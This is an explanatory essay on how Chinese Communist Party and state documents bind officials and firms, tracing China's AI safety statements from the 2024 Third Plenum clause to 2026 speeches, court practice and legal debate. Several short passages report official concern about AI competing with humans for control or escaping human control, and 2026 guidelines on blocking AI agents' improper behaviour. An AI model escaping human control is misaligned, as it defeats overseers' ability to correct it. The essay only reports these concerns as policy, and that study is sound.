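# How Communist Party policy documents on AI safety bind officials and firms in China

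## What do the Party and the state issue, and what can "binding" mean?

China has two sets of governing institutions. The state has a legislature, a cabinet, ministries and courts. The Chinese Communist Party, in power since 1949, has its own committees at every level from the capital down to the township, and each committee outranks the government at its level. Both the Party and the state issue a very large number of written instructions, only a small fraction of which are laws.

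Since 2024 the Party's leaders have called for oversight of AI safety in a Central Committee decision, at a Politburo study session and in later guidelines. None of these is legislation. Whether they bind anyone depends on the kind of statement and on what an official or company stands to lose by ignoring it.

### The institutions

The Central Committee, with about two hundred full members, is formally the Party's highest authority between its five-yearly congresses. It usually meets once a year, in a session called a plenum. Between plenums, the Politburo, made up of about two dozen of those members, makes the decisions. A handful of Politburo members form its Standing Committee, led by the General Secretary, Xi Jinping. Each body also approves a different level of the Party's internal rules. Under its 2019 regulations on rule-making (reprinted by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2019), a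 plenum normally approves codes of conduct for the whole membership, the Politburo approves regulations for a whole field of Party work, and the Standing Committee approves most of the more detailed provisions.

On the state side, article 10 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) reserves legislative power to the Congress, which is the national parliament, and its Standing Committee. The State Council, the cabinet under the premier, makes administrative regulations, and the ministries beneath it make rules. Article 3 of the law places all legislation under the Party's leadership. The State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017) requires ministries and local governments to give effect to the Party's policies and decisions when they make rules, and to report rules on major economic or social matters to the Party committee or Party group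 at their own level.

The most important body for AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), belongs to both the Party and the state. It is the main regulator of online content and public AI services. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), it began in 2011 as a State Council sub-office for managing the internet and later merged with the office of a Party group on cybersecurity. In 2018 the State Council called the result "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it among the bodies directly under the Central Committee. Its Party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, but it typically uses its state name when it punishes companies. The Party's regulation on its working organs, *中国共产党工作机关条例（试行）*, permits such mergers if the merged body stays under the Party committee. The Party office also takes part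 in state lawmaking. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page that tracks the statute, lists it among the law's principal drafters.

Rank determines who can instruct whom, under rules that the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council issued jointly in 2012 (党政机关公文处理工作条例). The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China hosts the Chinese text under the title *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*. Instructions go down lines of subordination, normally one level at a time. A ministry can write to its counterpart departments in the provinces, but it may not give orders to a provincial Party committee or government. To instruct every province to watch for AI risks, it needs the State Council's consent and must record that consent in the document.

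### The texts

The 2012 rules set out fifteen types of official document, including decisions, opinions and notices. Laws, standards, press reports and speeches are not among the fifteen, though they often contain the same phrases. The table is ordered roughly from most to least legal weight.

| Text | Who issues it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Ranks below only the Constitution; nothing else can create a crime |
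| Administrative regulation | State Council | Carries out a law, or covers matters within the cabinet's own powers |
| Ministerial rule | A ministry or similar body | Carries out a law or a State Council text |
| Central Committee decision | Central Committee | Settles important matters and assigns the work |
| Joint opinion | Party and state organs together, often the two general offices | Gives views on an important question and ways to handle it |
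| Notice | Any Party or state organ | Passes down tasks for lower bodies to carry out, or forwards another text |
| Meeting readout | Official media, usually the news agency Xinhua | Summarises a leadership meeting, often as its only public record |
| Leader's speech | The leader; a Party organ may print and circulate it | Sets direction, in no fixed form |
| Standard | National standards bodies | Gives technical specifications, compulsory if marked GB and voluntary if marked GB/T |
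| Industry pledge | Companies or their association | Makes a public promise |

Only the first three rows are ranked by statute. Under article 99 of the Legislation Law, laws prevail over administrative regulations, and administrative regulations prevail over rules. That ranking does not include Central Committee decisions, but politically they stand above all three, because ministers have to write rules that carry them out and parliament legislates under the Central Committee's leadership.

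Article 91 also bars ministries from adding to anyone's obligations, including those of AI companies, without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. A document issued by the Party alone does not provide that basis.

Normative documents rank below rules and are official texts that direct conduct without being legislation. Hand's *Understanding China's System for Addressing Legislative Conflicts* counts 239 laws, 714 administrative regulations and about 12,000 rules in force at the end of 2011, while estimates for normative documents ran into the millions. Chinese speakers call them "red-headed" documents, after the letterhead. Horsley's *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* mentions some absurd ones that forbade employees to take a vacation. In 2018 the General Office of the State Council, the cabinet's secretariat, issued *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知*,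 a circular that bars agencies from using normative documents to create licences or penalties, or to add unlawfully to the duties of citizens and firms.

The Party has a parallel hierarchy of documents. Its codified internal rules, the Party regulations (*dangnei fagui*), each have one of seven titles, such as "code", "regulation" or "provisions", and the Party enforces them through its own discipline. "Opinion" and "notice" are not among the seven, so a Party text with either title is at most a normative document. Even so, a notice from the Central Committee prevails over a formal regulation from a province, because under the Party's 2019 regulations on rule-making, a provincial committee's Party regulations may not conflict with the centre's normative documents.

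Speeches are harder to place. Party organs must normally file their normative documents with the level above for review, but the 2019 rules on filing exempt documents that print leaders' speeches, along with meeting minutes and yearly lists of priorities. This exemption does not show that speeches rank low. The Chinese legal scholar Yan Yingquan (闫) argues in *论党内法规概念体系的构造与边界* that leaders' speeches and documents stating the Party's positions belong above or outside the system of Party regulations.

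A formal document has an addressee and a number. The number combines a code for the issuing organ, the year and a serial number: 国办发〔2018〕37号 is the 37th document that the State Council's General Office issued in that series in 2018. A joint document takes the lead organ's number. The 2012 rules are 中办发〔2012〕14号, where 中办 stands for the Central Committee's General Office, so the Party side led. An authorised published copy has the same force as the numbered original. A readout has no number or addressee, and officials who want to act on one usually wait for a numbered document that passes the message on, or write one themselves.

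Much of the work with official documents is passing them on. The 2012 rules took effect on 1 July of that year. On 30 November, the Party and president's offices of East China University of Science and Technology, in Shanghai, issued a notice, *华东理工大学关于转发《党政机关公文处理工作条例》的通知* (2012), under which the university's documents would follow the rules from that day. The General Office's 2018 circular forbids offices from "implementing" a document merely by copying it into another.

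Standards can become binding the same way. The Standardization Administration of China's *党政机关公文格式* (2012), which fixes the paper size and layout of official documents, is marked GB/T, meaning voluntary. But Article 10 of the 2012 rules requires every Party and government organ to follow it, so the standard is binding on a county office while remaining voluntary for a company that sells stationery.

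### Four senses of "binding"

The General Office says that state agencies' normative documents have "general binding force" (普遍约束力). DigiChina says that agencies' opinions and notices are not legally enforceable. Both descriptions are accurate, because people use "binding" for at least four situations. A court may be able to enforce the text against a citizen or a firm. The Party may be able to punish members who defy it. An official's career may depend on carrying it out. Or a firm may suffer consequences for ignoring it, whether or not a court would enforce it. A text's directive force, meaning how far it changes what officials or firms do, can come from any of these.

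A hypothetical example helps to distinguish them. Suppose the two general offices issue a joint opinion on the digital economy to provincial Party committees, provincial governments and ministries. One sentence instructs them to "strengthen AI risk monitoring". Suppose also that a chatbot company in Hangzhou does no monitoring.

The sentence has no effect on the company in court, because it is addressed to officials and contains neither a duty for firms nor a penalty. Putting the words into a statute would not change this, as a real example shows. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to "stronger risk monitoring and assessment, and safety supervision", in the English summary of Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). (The Chinese word for "safety" here, *anquan*, also means "security".) The Chinese text quoted in 金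 (2026), *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, has the state as its grammatical subject throughout and places no duty on companies.

The same amendment did raise fines for other failures. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), an operator of critical information infrastructure that neglects its cybersecurity duties now risks a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about US$1.43 million) if the consequences are especially grave. Other network operators risk up to 2 million yuan for grave consequences, such as a large data leak. The Hangzhou company could therefore be fined heavily for losing its users' data, but not, under article 20 alone, for failing to look for AI risks. To enforce such a duty against the company in court, a ministry would need a rule that makes the duty concrete, such as by requiring a quarterly risk report, and a higher-ranking text to base the rule on. Courts do use Party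 documents in less direct ways, but not as an independent ground for a fine.

**Party discipline** applies to Party members. The joint opinion is not a Party regulation, but members still may not defy it. Under the Chinese Communist Party's regulation on internal supervision (*中国共产党党内监督条例*), supervision covers whether organisations carry out the Party's policies and whether individual members obey the organisation. A provincial Party secretary who announced that his province would ignore AI risks would be in serious trouble. One who set up a working group that never met would be much harder to punish, because "strengthen" sets no minimum. Party discipline could reach the founder of the Hangzhou company only if she is a Party member.

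An official's **career** can suffer even if they break no law or Party rule. Suppose the province turns the sentence into a yearly target for the number of AI companies each city inspects, and scores mayors on it. A mayor who misses the target may lose a promotion to one who met it. If the province sets no target, the sentence competes for the mayor's time with work that does have targets. Drafters know this, and the General Office wrote its 2018 restrictions on normative documents into the index superiors use to assess how lawfully local governments behave. Official circulars praise those who comply and criticise those who do not.

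The last sense of "binding" concerns the **consequences for the firm**. For example, an official from the local cyberspace office might telephone a company, mention the joint opinion and ask for a monthly risk report. No court would fine the company if it refused, but the same office polices it under several other laws, and the company will have to deal with that office again next month.

The best-known case of this kind is the ride-hailing company DiDi, which raised US$4.4 billion on the New York stock exchange in 2021, reportedly after the CAC had asked it to wait for a cybersecurity review. DigiChina notes that the share sale needed no Chinese government approval under the law and practice of the time. Two days after the sale, the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review and suspended new registrations, and it soon ordered DiDi's apps out of Chinese app stores. The company's market value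 halved, and more than a year later the CAC fined it US$1.2 billion.

The DiDi case is strong evidence that a regulator can hurt a company, but weaker evidence that DiDi was punished for ignoring a request. DigiChina says only that DiDi "may have angered" the regulator. The CAC formally fined DiDi for breaching three statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Other firms had to guess whether ignoring the request or breaking the statutes led to the fine, and a cautious general counsel would advise against both.

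The form of an instruction determines in which of the four senses it binds. If Xi gives the instruction at a Politburo meeting and Xinhua reports it, there is nothing for a court to apply or the company to comply with, but provincial leaders have a stronger reason to act than the joint opinion gave them. If a ministry requires quarterly reports in a valid rule, the company's lawyers will take the requirement seriously whether or not any mayor's promotion depends on it. If the company signs an industry pledge to monitor its own models, breaking the pledge exposes no member to Party discipline and probably no court will enforce it, but the local cyberspace office can cite the signed promise when it calls the company.

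## What have China's leaders said about AI safety since 2024?

China's leaders made five main statements on AI safety between July 2024 and September 2026. The table shows who issued each one, whom it addresses, its main verbs in English translation, and any deadline. None of the published versions has a document number.

| Statement | Issuer | Addressee | Verbs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
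| Third Plenum Decision, July 2024 | Central Committee | Party committees at all levels | "institute" | 2029 |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Xi Jinping, as summarised by Xinhua | None named | "hasten", "build" | None |
| Proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 | Central Committee | The state bodies that write the plan | "strengthen", "improve" | The plan period, 2026–2030 |
| Speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | Xi Jinping | A conference audience | "pay close attention", "remain" | None |
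| Magazine essay, September 2026 | Chen Yixin, Minister of State Security | The magazine's readers | "strengthen" | None |

### The Third Plenum clause

At its third plenum, from 15 to 18 July 2024, the Central Committee adopted a fifty-page Decision on reform. Leaders have often used third plenums to launch economic reforms, most famously in 1978. Bit Wise counts 300 reform measures in the Decision in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. The official translation is titled *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (CPC Central Committee, 2024), but the Chinese title uses 决定 ("decision"), which China's rules on official documents distinguish from a resolution (决议). Item 3 of the Decision requires officials to complete all the reforms by 2029, the eightieth anniversary of the People's Republic.

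The measure on AI safety is twelve characters long: 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

The Decision has fifteen parts and sixty numbered items. The clause is at the end of item 51, in Part XIII on national security, which also covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biological hazards and cybersecurity. Item 8 lists AI among the strategic industries that the state will promote, and in item 40, on governing the internet, the Party promises better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI. A passage on international cooperation also mentions AI. Only item 51 is about AI safety, so an official who promotes industry can study item 8 without seeing the safety clause.

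The Central Committee promised to "refine" the existing system for food and drug safety and "strengthen" the existing one for cybersecurity. The clause on AI instead uses 建立, to institute or establish, which implies that China did not yet have such a system. The CAC had issued measures on generative AI the year before, so the drafters presumably wanted something broader.

Item 51 is also stricter about some of the other fields it covers than about AI. Food and drugs have a "responsibility system", meaning that named leaders answer for the field and face punishment when it goes wrong. For workplace accidents, the Central Committee wanted retroactive investigations to determine who was liable. The AI clause includes neither measure and names no department to do the work. Item 57 makes Party committees at all levels responsible for carrying out the Central Committee's decisions, and item 60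 leaves departments and regions to set timelines and assign each reform to a competent department.

Xi told the plenum in *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee* that he had headed the group that drafted the resolution. The group worked for about seven months, received 1,911 comments on the draft and made 221 changes. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, traces the idea of an AI safety oversight system to an earlier document, the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal that China published in October 2023.

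Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Bit Wise quotes, called the clause the clearest sign so far that worries about AI safety had reached China's top leaders and that the leaders meant to act. A month later, Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress.

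### How to translate it

The last word of the clause, 制度 (*zhidu*), has no exact English equivalent. It can refer to an office's attendance rules, and it is also the word for "system" in "the socialist system". The Decision's official translators rendered 监管制度 as "oversight systems" in item 51 but as "oversight institutions" in item 7, which is about the market economy. China Media Project prefers "AI safety supervision and regulation system". An article by two Chinese economists, Zhang and Li (2025), has the English title *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*.

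The choice matters for anyone judging in 2029 whether China has done what the Central Committee asked. If 制度 means rules, one CAC regulation on AI safety might be enough. If it means institutions, the task might require a new regulator, or at least an existing one with a clear mandate. If it means a system, the task would require rules, a regulator, technical tests and penalties that work together. The Chinese term allows all three readings and doesn't distinguish singular from plural, so the official in charge will have a lot of freedom to declare success.

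Zhang and Li, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, take the broadest view. They describe a governance system with its own goals, mechanisms, structure and tools, in which the government leads and markets and communities help. They also recommend the system as a first step that would release new sources of economic growth. This is an unusual argument for safety regulation, but it fits the Decision, whose main subject is economic reform.

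The other difficult word is *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. Item 51 uses it in the terms for food safety, workplace safety and cybersecurity. For biological hazards, the translators used both meanings and wrote "biosafety and biosecurity". For AI they chose "safety", whereas translators of some earlier official documents had used "security", as *2024 in Review* notes in AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. This is only weak evidence of a change of mind, because officials work from the Chinese text, which is the same under either translation.

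### What the study guide adds

After a plenum, the Party publishes material to help its members study the result, including a book of questions and answers. Two publishing houses compiled the book, one belonging to the Party's Propaganda Department and the other to its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translates part of it.

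The book shows how the Party expands a short phrase into a programme. Question 16 covers the clause on social credit and regulatory systems (监管制度) from item 7 and lists five tasks based on it: new legislation, data sharing, joint rewards and punishments, a market in credit services, and propaganda. If officials treat the AI clause the same way, they will expect several other measures as well as a law.

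The Party's study guide says that safety must not be sacrificed for development, according to *AI Safety in China*. The guide also urges "forward-looking prevention" and guidance that sets constraints, but it gives no test for deciding when safety has been sacrificed. The Decision is less direct. Item 4 tells officials to handle the relationship between development and security "properly", without saying what to do when the two conflict. A speaker in *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited the official study materials. That gives the guide's statement on safety more authority than a publisher's commentary would normally have.

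### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a "collective study session" (集体学习) on AI. These sessions take place roughly every six weeks. An outside expert usually lectures, the members discuss the subject, and Xi gives a speech. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao started them after becoming General Secretary in 2002. Party staff may rehearse the lecture up to three times, and one professor who spoke in 2013 said he needed more than three months to prepare.

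Because so much preparation goes into a study session, the leader usually uses it to announce a view he already holds. Ministries sometimes cite the leader's remarks afterwards, though it can take years. In 2021, for example, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology quoted a 2019 study session in its guiding opinions on blockchain.

The lecturer in 2025 was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who works on computer vision and pattern recognition. The only public record of Xi's speech is Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Its headline is about self-reliance, practical applications and "orderly" development. Six paragraphs summarise the speech. One is about risk, and the others are mostly about research, chips, industry, talent and international cooperation.

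In that paragraph Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges". He wanted officials to work faster on laws and regulations, policies, norms for applying AI, and ethical guidelines. He then asked them to build a system for monitoring the technology, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies (构建技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系). The stated aim was AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable".

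He did not say who should build the system, by when, or what sort of event should trigger a warning. It is also unclear whether he meant one system or several. The translation in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* uses "system", which suggests that somebody would connect the three functions. The translation of the Xinhua report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses "systems", which ministries could build separately.

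The Politburo had held one earlier session on AI, on 31 October 2018, where Gao Wen of Peking University lectured. The leaders already wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" then. The 2025 summary repeated that phrase and added monitoring, early warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China calls this list one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in a high-level Chinese document up to that point, and says the government had never before used "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI. The 2025 summary also gives a paragraph to international cooperation, which ChinaTalk describes as completely new.

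### How much did the session signal?

Specialists disagreed about this within days. Stanford University's DigiChina project collected their comments in Webster and Loke's *Forum*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought that Xi had acknowledged AI safety concerns more directly than ever before, and that such concrete instructions suggested regulation was imminent. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since earlier Party statements. The summary does not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence, and Zheng does not work in any of the currently fashionable areas.

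Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a middle position. They agreed with Singer that the word "unprecedented" and a full paragraph on safety were unusual, but pointed out that China's 2021 ethics guidelines for AI and the national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, already contained similar mechanisms. Standards bodies also had detailed work plans, so it was unclear whether Xi's speech would make them work faster. Wagner and Zhou concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy.

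The Third Plenum Decision supports Wagner and Zhou. Nine months before the session, the Central Committee had promised monitoring and early warning for threats to national security in item 50 and for biological hazards in item 51. Item 45, on public health, combined monitoring, early warning and emergency response for infectious disease. Xi was extending to AI a set of tools that Chinese officials already used for epidemics and disasters. This matters because he was telling emergency planners that AI is now partly their responsibility, but it is much weaker evidence that officials had new regulations for AI companies ready to publish.

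Another possible source for the phrase is Chinese experts on AI safety. ChinaTalk notices a resemblance to papers circulated at a summit in Paris earlier in 2025 by the China AI Safety and Development Association, a new body that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. One of the association's aims was to set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who is prominent in this debate, lectured to the Politburo on emergency management in 2019. If the phrase came from these experts, "risk" in Xi's speech may include the extreme risks that worry them. Wagner and Zhou think this plausible, but Xi gave no examples, so the summary is not enough to confirm it.

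### What later texts repeated

Six months later, on 23 October 2025, the Central Committee adopted a proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The Party proposes the outline of a five-year plan, the State Council drafts the plan, and the National People's Congress votes on it. The Congress voted on this plan in March 2026.

The proposal's main passage on AI is in item 14, on "Digital China", in the part on scientific and technological self-reliance. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, the Central Committee wanted to carry out the "AI+" programme in full, spreading AI through industry, culture, public services and government, and to "seize the commanding heights" of AI's industrial use. It then told officials, in one sentence, to strengthen AI governance and improve "relevant laws, regulations,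 policy systems, application norms, and ethical guidelines".

That list is the one Xi gave in April, in the same order. Item 14 omits the other half of his request, which was for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also omits the word "hasten", which Xi had used about these same laws and norms.

Monitoring appears instead in article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, alongside safety supervision (安全监管), which is also the core of the Third Plenum clause. The article omits early warning and emergency response, so it combines part of Xi's 2025 phrase with part of the Central Committee's from 2024. This does not prove that the drafters borrowed the words, because "risk monitoring" was already common in Chinese policy documents, but it fits the usual pattern, in which lower-ranking texts borrow leaders' words selectively.

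A general law on AI has moved more slowly. In August 2026, sixteen months after Xi asked for faster work on legislation, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Research comes before drafting, so Singer's prediction of imminent action looks too strong if he meant a law. It looks more accurate for narrower rules. In May 2026, for example, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that cover discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, which are much the same functions as monitoring and emergency response.

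### Xi on human control, and the minister on hostile forces

In July 2026 Xi spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to The Straits Times, he said the authorities should pay close attention to both "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, roughly those that arise within the technology and those that follow from its use. He also said that AI should "always remain under human control".

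In Shanghai Xi specified that humans should be in control, which is clearer than the old slogan. "Controllable" (可控) has at least two meanings in Chinese policy, and both occur in the April 2025 summary. Applied to chips and software, in the phrase 自主可控, it means that China does not depend on foreign suppliers. Applied to AI, in "safe, reliable and controllable", it could mean that operators control the system, or that the state does. Xi's wording suggests that the worry must at least include AI escaping human control. Lower-ranking officials had raised this earlier, in a technical framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024, which said that AI competing with humans for control could not be ruled out.

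Part of the audience for a conference speech is foreign, and a provincial official could not tell from this one what to do in practice. It is useful because the CAC or a standards committee can quote it at the start of its own documents.

Two months later Chen Yixin, who heads China's civilian intelligence service as Minister of State Security, published an essay with a very different emphasis. It appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages. According to Bloomberg's account on NDTV Profit, his main concern was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes, generated text and social media bots to spread political rumours and divide society. He also warned that AI would help foreign intelligence agencies collect state data and trade secrets, and that countries ahead in AI might monopolise technical standards. The Straits Times adds that he named two American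 models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, and called for comprehensive improvements to AI security.

Chen had already written about AI in April 2025, ten days before the Politburo session. In an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, he asked for better risk assessment so that new technologies would be "safe, reliable and controllable". AI Safety in China took the slogan as a hint that he worried about losing control of AI. His 2026 essay makes that interpretation less convincing, since the dangers that Bloomberg and Reuters report from it come mostly from people, particularly foreigners.

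Both men can claim to be following the Third Plenum clause because *anquan* can mean safety or security. If it means safety, the system the clause calls for should keep AI under human control, as Xi asked in Shanghai, and should apply mainly to Chinese developers. If it means security, the system should protect the Party and the state from adversaries who have AI. An official can therefore spend the whole AI *anquan* budget on detecting foreign deepfakes, test no Chinese model for dangerous behaviour, and report that the work is on schedule for 2029.

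## Are Party documents law?

The Third Plenum clause is not a law, so an official does not act illegally by reading it that way. The Legislation Law does not cover Central Committee decisions, Party regulations or joint opinions. Under article 16 of the Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and rules can create an administrative penalty, so a regulator cannot fine a company based on a Party document alone.

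That is the formal answer, and most Chinese law professors would give it. What Chinese judges do is less tidy.

### The limits on agencies' documents

The State Council's 2018 circular bans the use of normative documents to create penalties or new duties. It also sets a procedure for issuing them, as Horsley explains. Before issuing a significant document, an agency must assess whether it is necessary, consult the public, check that it is legal and decide on it collectively. It must then publish the document, because it cannot enforce an unpublished one.

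The circular covers only documents that a government authority issues under its statutory powers. It does not cover a Party committee's notices or, presumably, anything the CAC issues purely under its Party name. The Party's own filing system gives companies no opportunity to object.

The circular also does not stop an agency from spelling out a duty that already exists in law. A CAC notice that tells AI firms how to protect users' data may be valid, because several statutes require them to protect it. A lawyer who receives such a notice will therefore want to know which statute imposes the duty.

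### What a court can do about a bad document

The Administrative Litigation Law, in force since 1990, originally allowed courts to review only specific acts, such as a fine or the refusal of a licence. Since the legislature amended it in 2014, a person who sues over such an act can also ask the court, under article 53, to examine the normative document behind it. The article covers documents from ministries, local governments and local departments, but not ministerial rules, State Council documents or anything issued by the Party. A court that finds a document unlawful cannot annul it. Under article 64, the court disregards the document when judging the act and sends suggestions to the agency that wrote it.

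If the hypothetical chatbot company in Hangzhou were fined for breaking a city notice that requires monthly risk reports, it could sue over the fine and ask the court to examine the notice. It would have a good case, because the Supreme People's Court told judges in 2018 to look for documents that exceed the issuer's authority, conflict with higher law or add obligations without a legal basis. But if the local cyberspace office only phoned to ask for the reports, the company would have no fine to contest and so could not challenge the notice in court.

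Courts sometimes rule against agencies. Hand describes a 2007 case in which the Suzhou Salt Bureau seized a local importer's industrial salt and fined the company for lacking a local transport licence. In 2011 the Supreme People's Court concluded that both the licence requirement and the penalties went beyond what national law and administrative regulations allowed.

Such outcomes depend on judges being willing to contradict a government agency. Yu Jun and Zhang Wen (2016), in *行政规范性文件司法审查权的实效性考察*, examined 14 cases from the Supreme People's Court's official gazette in which judges reviewed normative documents on the authority of the Court's own interpretations, before the legislature gave them that power by statute. They found that the power was not working well, because judges worked in a hierarchy built to implement policy and doubted that their power to review was legitimate. The 2014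 amendment could fix only the doubts about legitimacy.

He Haibo (2021), in *论法院对规范性文件的附带审查*, judged that the new procedure for court review of normative documents had achieved little. He wanted judges to examine the document behind an act on their own initiative, even if the plaintiff had not asked and the agency had not cited it. He compared normative documents to an ocean in which laws, regulations and rules are scattered islands. Limits on buying homes, penalties for "untrustworthy" conduct and the minimum living allowance for city residents all began in such documents. He added that some enforcement officers know only the documents and not the law.

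### What judges may cite

A Chinese court can cite a document in two ways. It can use the text as the basis of the judgment (裁判依据), the rule that decides the case, or only in the reasoning (说理依据), to explain why the result is right. According to Wang Jun's *民事裁判援引规章及行政规范性文件的审查义务*, the Supreme People's Court allows judges in administrative cases to cite ministerial rules directly, but judges in civil cases may use them only in the reasoning. In both kinds of case, judges may use a government agency's normative document in the reasoning if they first find it lawful and valid.

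State policy used to have a firmer legal basis in civil cases. Article 6 of the old General Principles of the Civil Law required people to follow state policy where no law applied. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, dropped this rule, but Peng Zhongli (2023), in *中国法律语境中的国家政策概念*, points out that the term "state policy" survives in many other statutes. For example, arbitrators of rural land contract disputes must still decide according to the facts, the law and state policy. Courts interpret the term broadly enough to include most normative documents from state bodies. Peng would restrict it to policies made by bodies with administrative power. Under that definition, a Central Committee decision would not itself be state policy, even if much state policy followed from it.

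### What judges have cited

For most of the reform era, legal scholars held that courts should not cite Party documents. In 2014, Chinese courts began putting tens of millions of judgments online, which let researchers test whether judges agreed. Liebman, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions*, studied about a million documents from Henan province and warned that the online record had gaps. In a study published in 2025, three of these four scholars and two others used a database of 42 million judgments to identify about 5,000 cases, decided between 2014 and 2018, in which courts had relied on Party documents.

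They concluded that courts turned to these documents for a mixture of four reasons:

- **Historical disputes.** Some quarrels go back decades, to a time when China had few statutes, and a Party document may be the only written rule from the period.
- **Gaps and necessity.** The law may simply not answer the question in front of the judge.
- **Shifting responsibility.** A judge can present an awkward decision as one that a Party body has already made.
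- **Alignment with policy.** A judge may want the result to agree with what the Party is trying to achieve, and to be seen to agree.

The second reason matters most for AI because, without a general AI law, a judge hearing a dispute about an AI agent that went wrong may have little else to cite.

Five thousand cases out of 42 million is about one judgment in 8,400. This refutes the claim, which many scholars believed or at least repeated, that Chinese courts do not rely on Party documents. It is much weaker evidence about the Party's influence over courts. Most of the 42 million judgments presumably concern matters like unpaid loans and divorces, which the statutes cover well. A judge who follows an instruction from the local Party committee also need not mention it in the judgment, so a count of citations will miss most of the influence that critics of Chinese courts worry about.

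Much of the Party regulation that the researchers saw in the 5,000 cases was mundane, so the cases are not evidence that the Party routinely overrides the law either. The true share could also be higher or lower than one in 8,400, because some judgments are missing and courts may be less likely to publish sensitive cases.

*The Role of CPC Regulations in Chinese Judicial Decisions* (Yang 2019) found that Party regulations generally played a supporting role in court decisions, and called them "soft laws". Yang traced citations of 29 important Party regulations. Litigants used them in argument, and judges sometimes cited them in their reasoning, particularly in administrative cases. Citations became more frequent over time. The 2025 study, by contrast, describes courts as relying on Party documents as a legal basis. The difference may come partly from the samples. Yang counted only codified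 Party regulations, whereas the 2025 study looked at Party documents in general, and an old notice about housing is more likely to settle a lawsuit than a code of conduct for Party members.

### Can a citizen use a Party document against an official?

In December 2016 the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued provisions that made leading officials personally responsible for promoting the rule of law in their areas. Yan Wang (2020) found 17 court cases between April 2017 and November 2019 in which litigants relied on the provisions. Most were attempts to make a local government disclose information.

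One group of plaintiffs in Guangdong asked their district government about land acquisition. The district pointed them to documents it had already published, and the city government upheld the reply. The plaintiffs sued, lost, and argued on appeal that both governments had violated the 2016 provisions. In 2019 the Guangdong High People's Court dismissed the appeal without mentioning the provisions.

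A man asked his local government to inspect two officials and sued when it failed to respond, citing the provisions as his legal basis. In March 2019, the Jiangsu High People's Court held that supervising particular individuals and managing Party leaders were internal Party matters, which could not be challenged in an administrative lawsuit. A Beijing court had accepted the provisions as supporting evidence in 2017, but it did not discuss them again and the plaintiff lost. Two plaintiffs in Beijing won in 2018, though the court found the provisions irrelevant.

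Under the Jiangsu court's reasoning, a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot also could not use the Third Plenum Decision to sue a provincial Party secretary for failing to set up an AI safety oversight system, because the Party judges whether the secretary has done his job. The parent could sue the company under the Civil Code.

### The argument over whether Party regulations are law

Over the past decade a group of prominent Chinese scholars has argued that Party documents should count as law. Their best evidence is how closely these documents resemble law. By July 2021 the Party had 3,615 regulations in force, with fixed titles, a hierarchy and a procedure for reviewing conflicts. In 2014 the Central Committee placed them within its "socialist rule of law" system, alongside state legislation. Judges already cite them. If "law" means the written rules by which a country is governed,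 then in China it includes the Party's rules.

Their opponents argue that only Party members have agreed to follow Party discipline. The Party had 96.7 million members at the end of 2021, roughly 7 per cent of the population. Non-members have no vote on Party regulations and cannot challenge them in court. If Party regulations were law, the Central Committee could impose duties on the whole population without going through the National People's Congress, and the separation between Party rules and state law, which China rebuilt after the Cultural Revolution, would lose much of its purpose.

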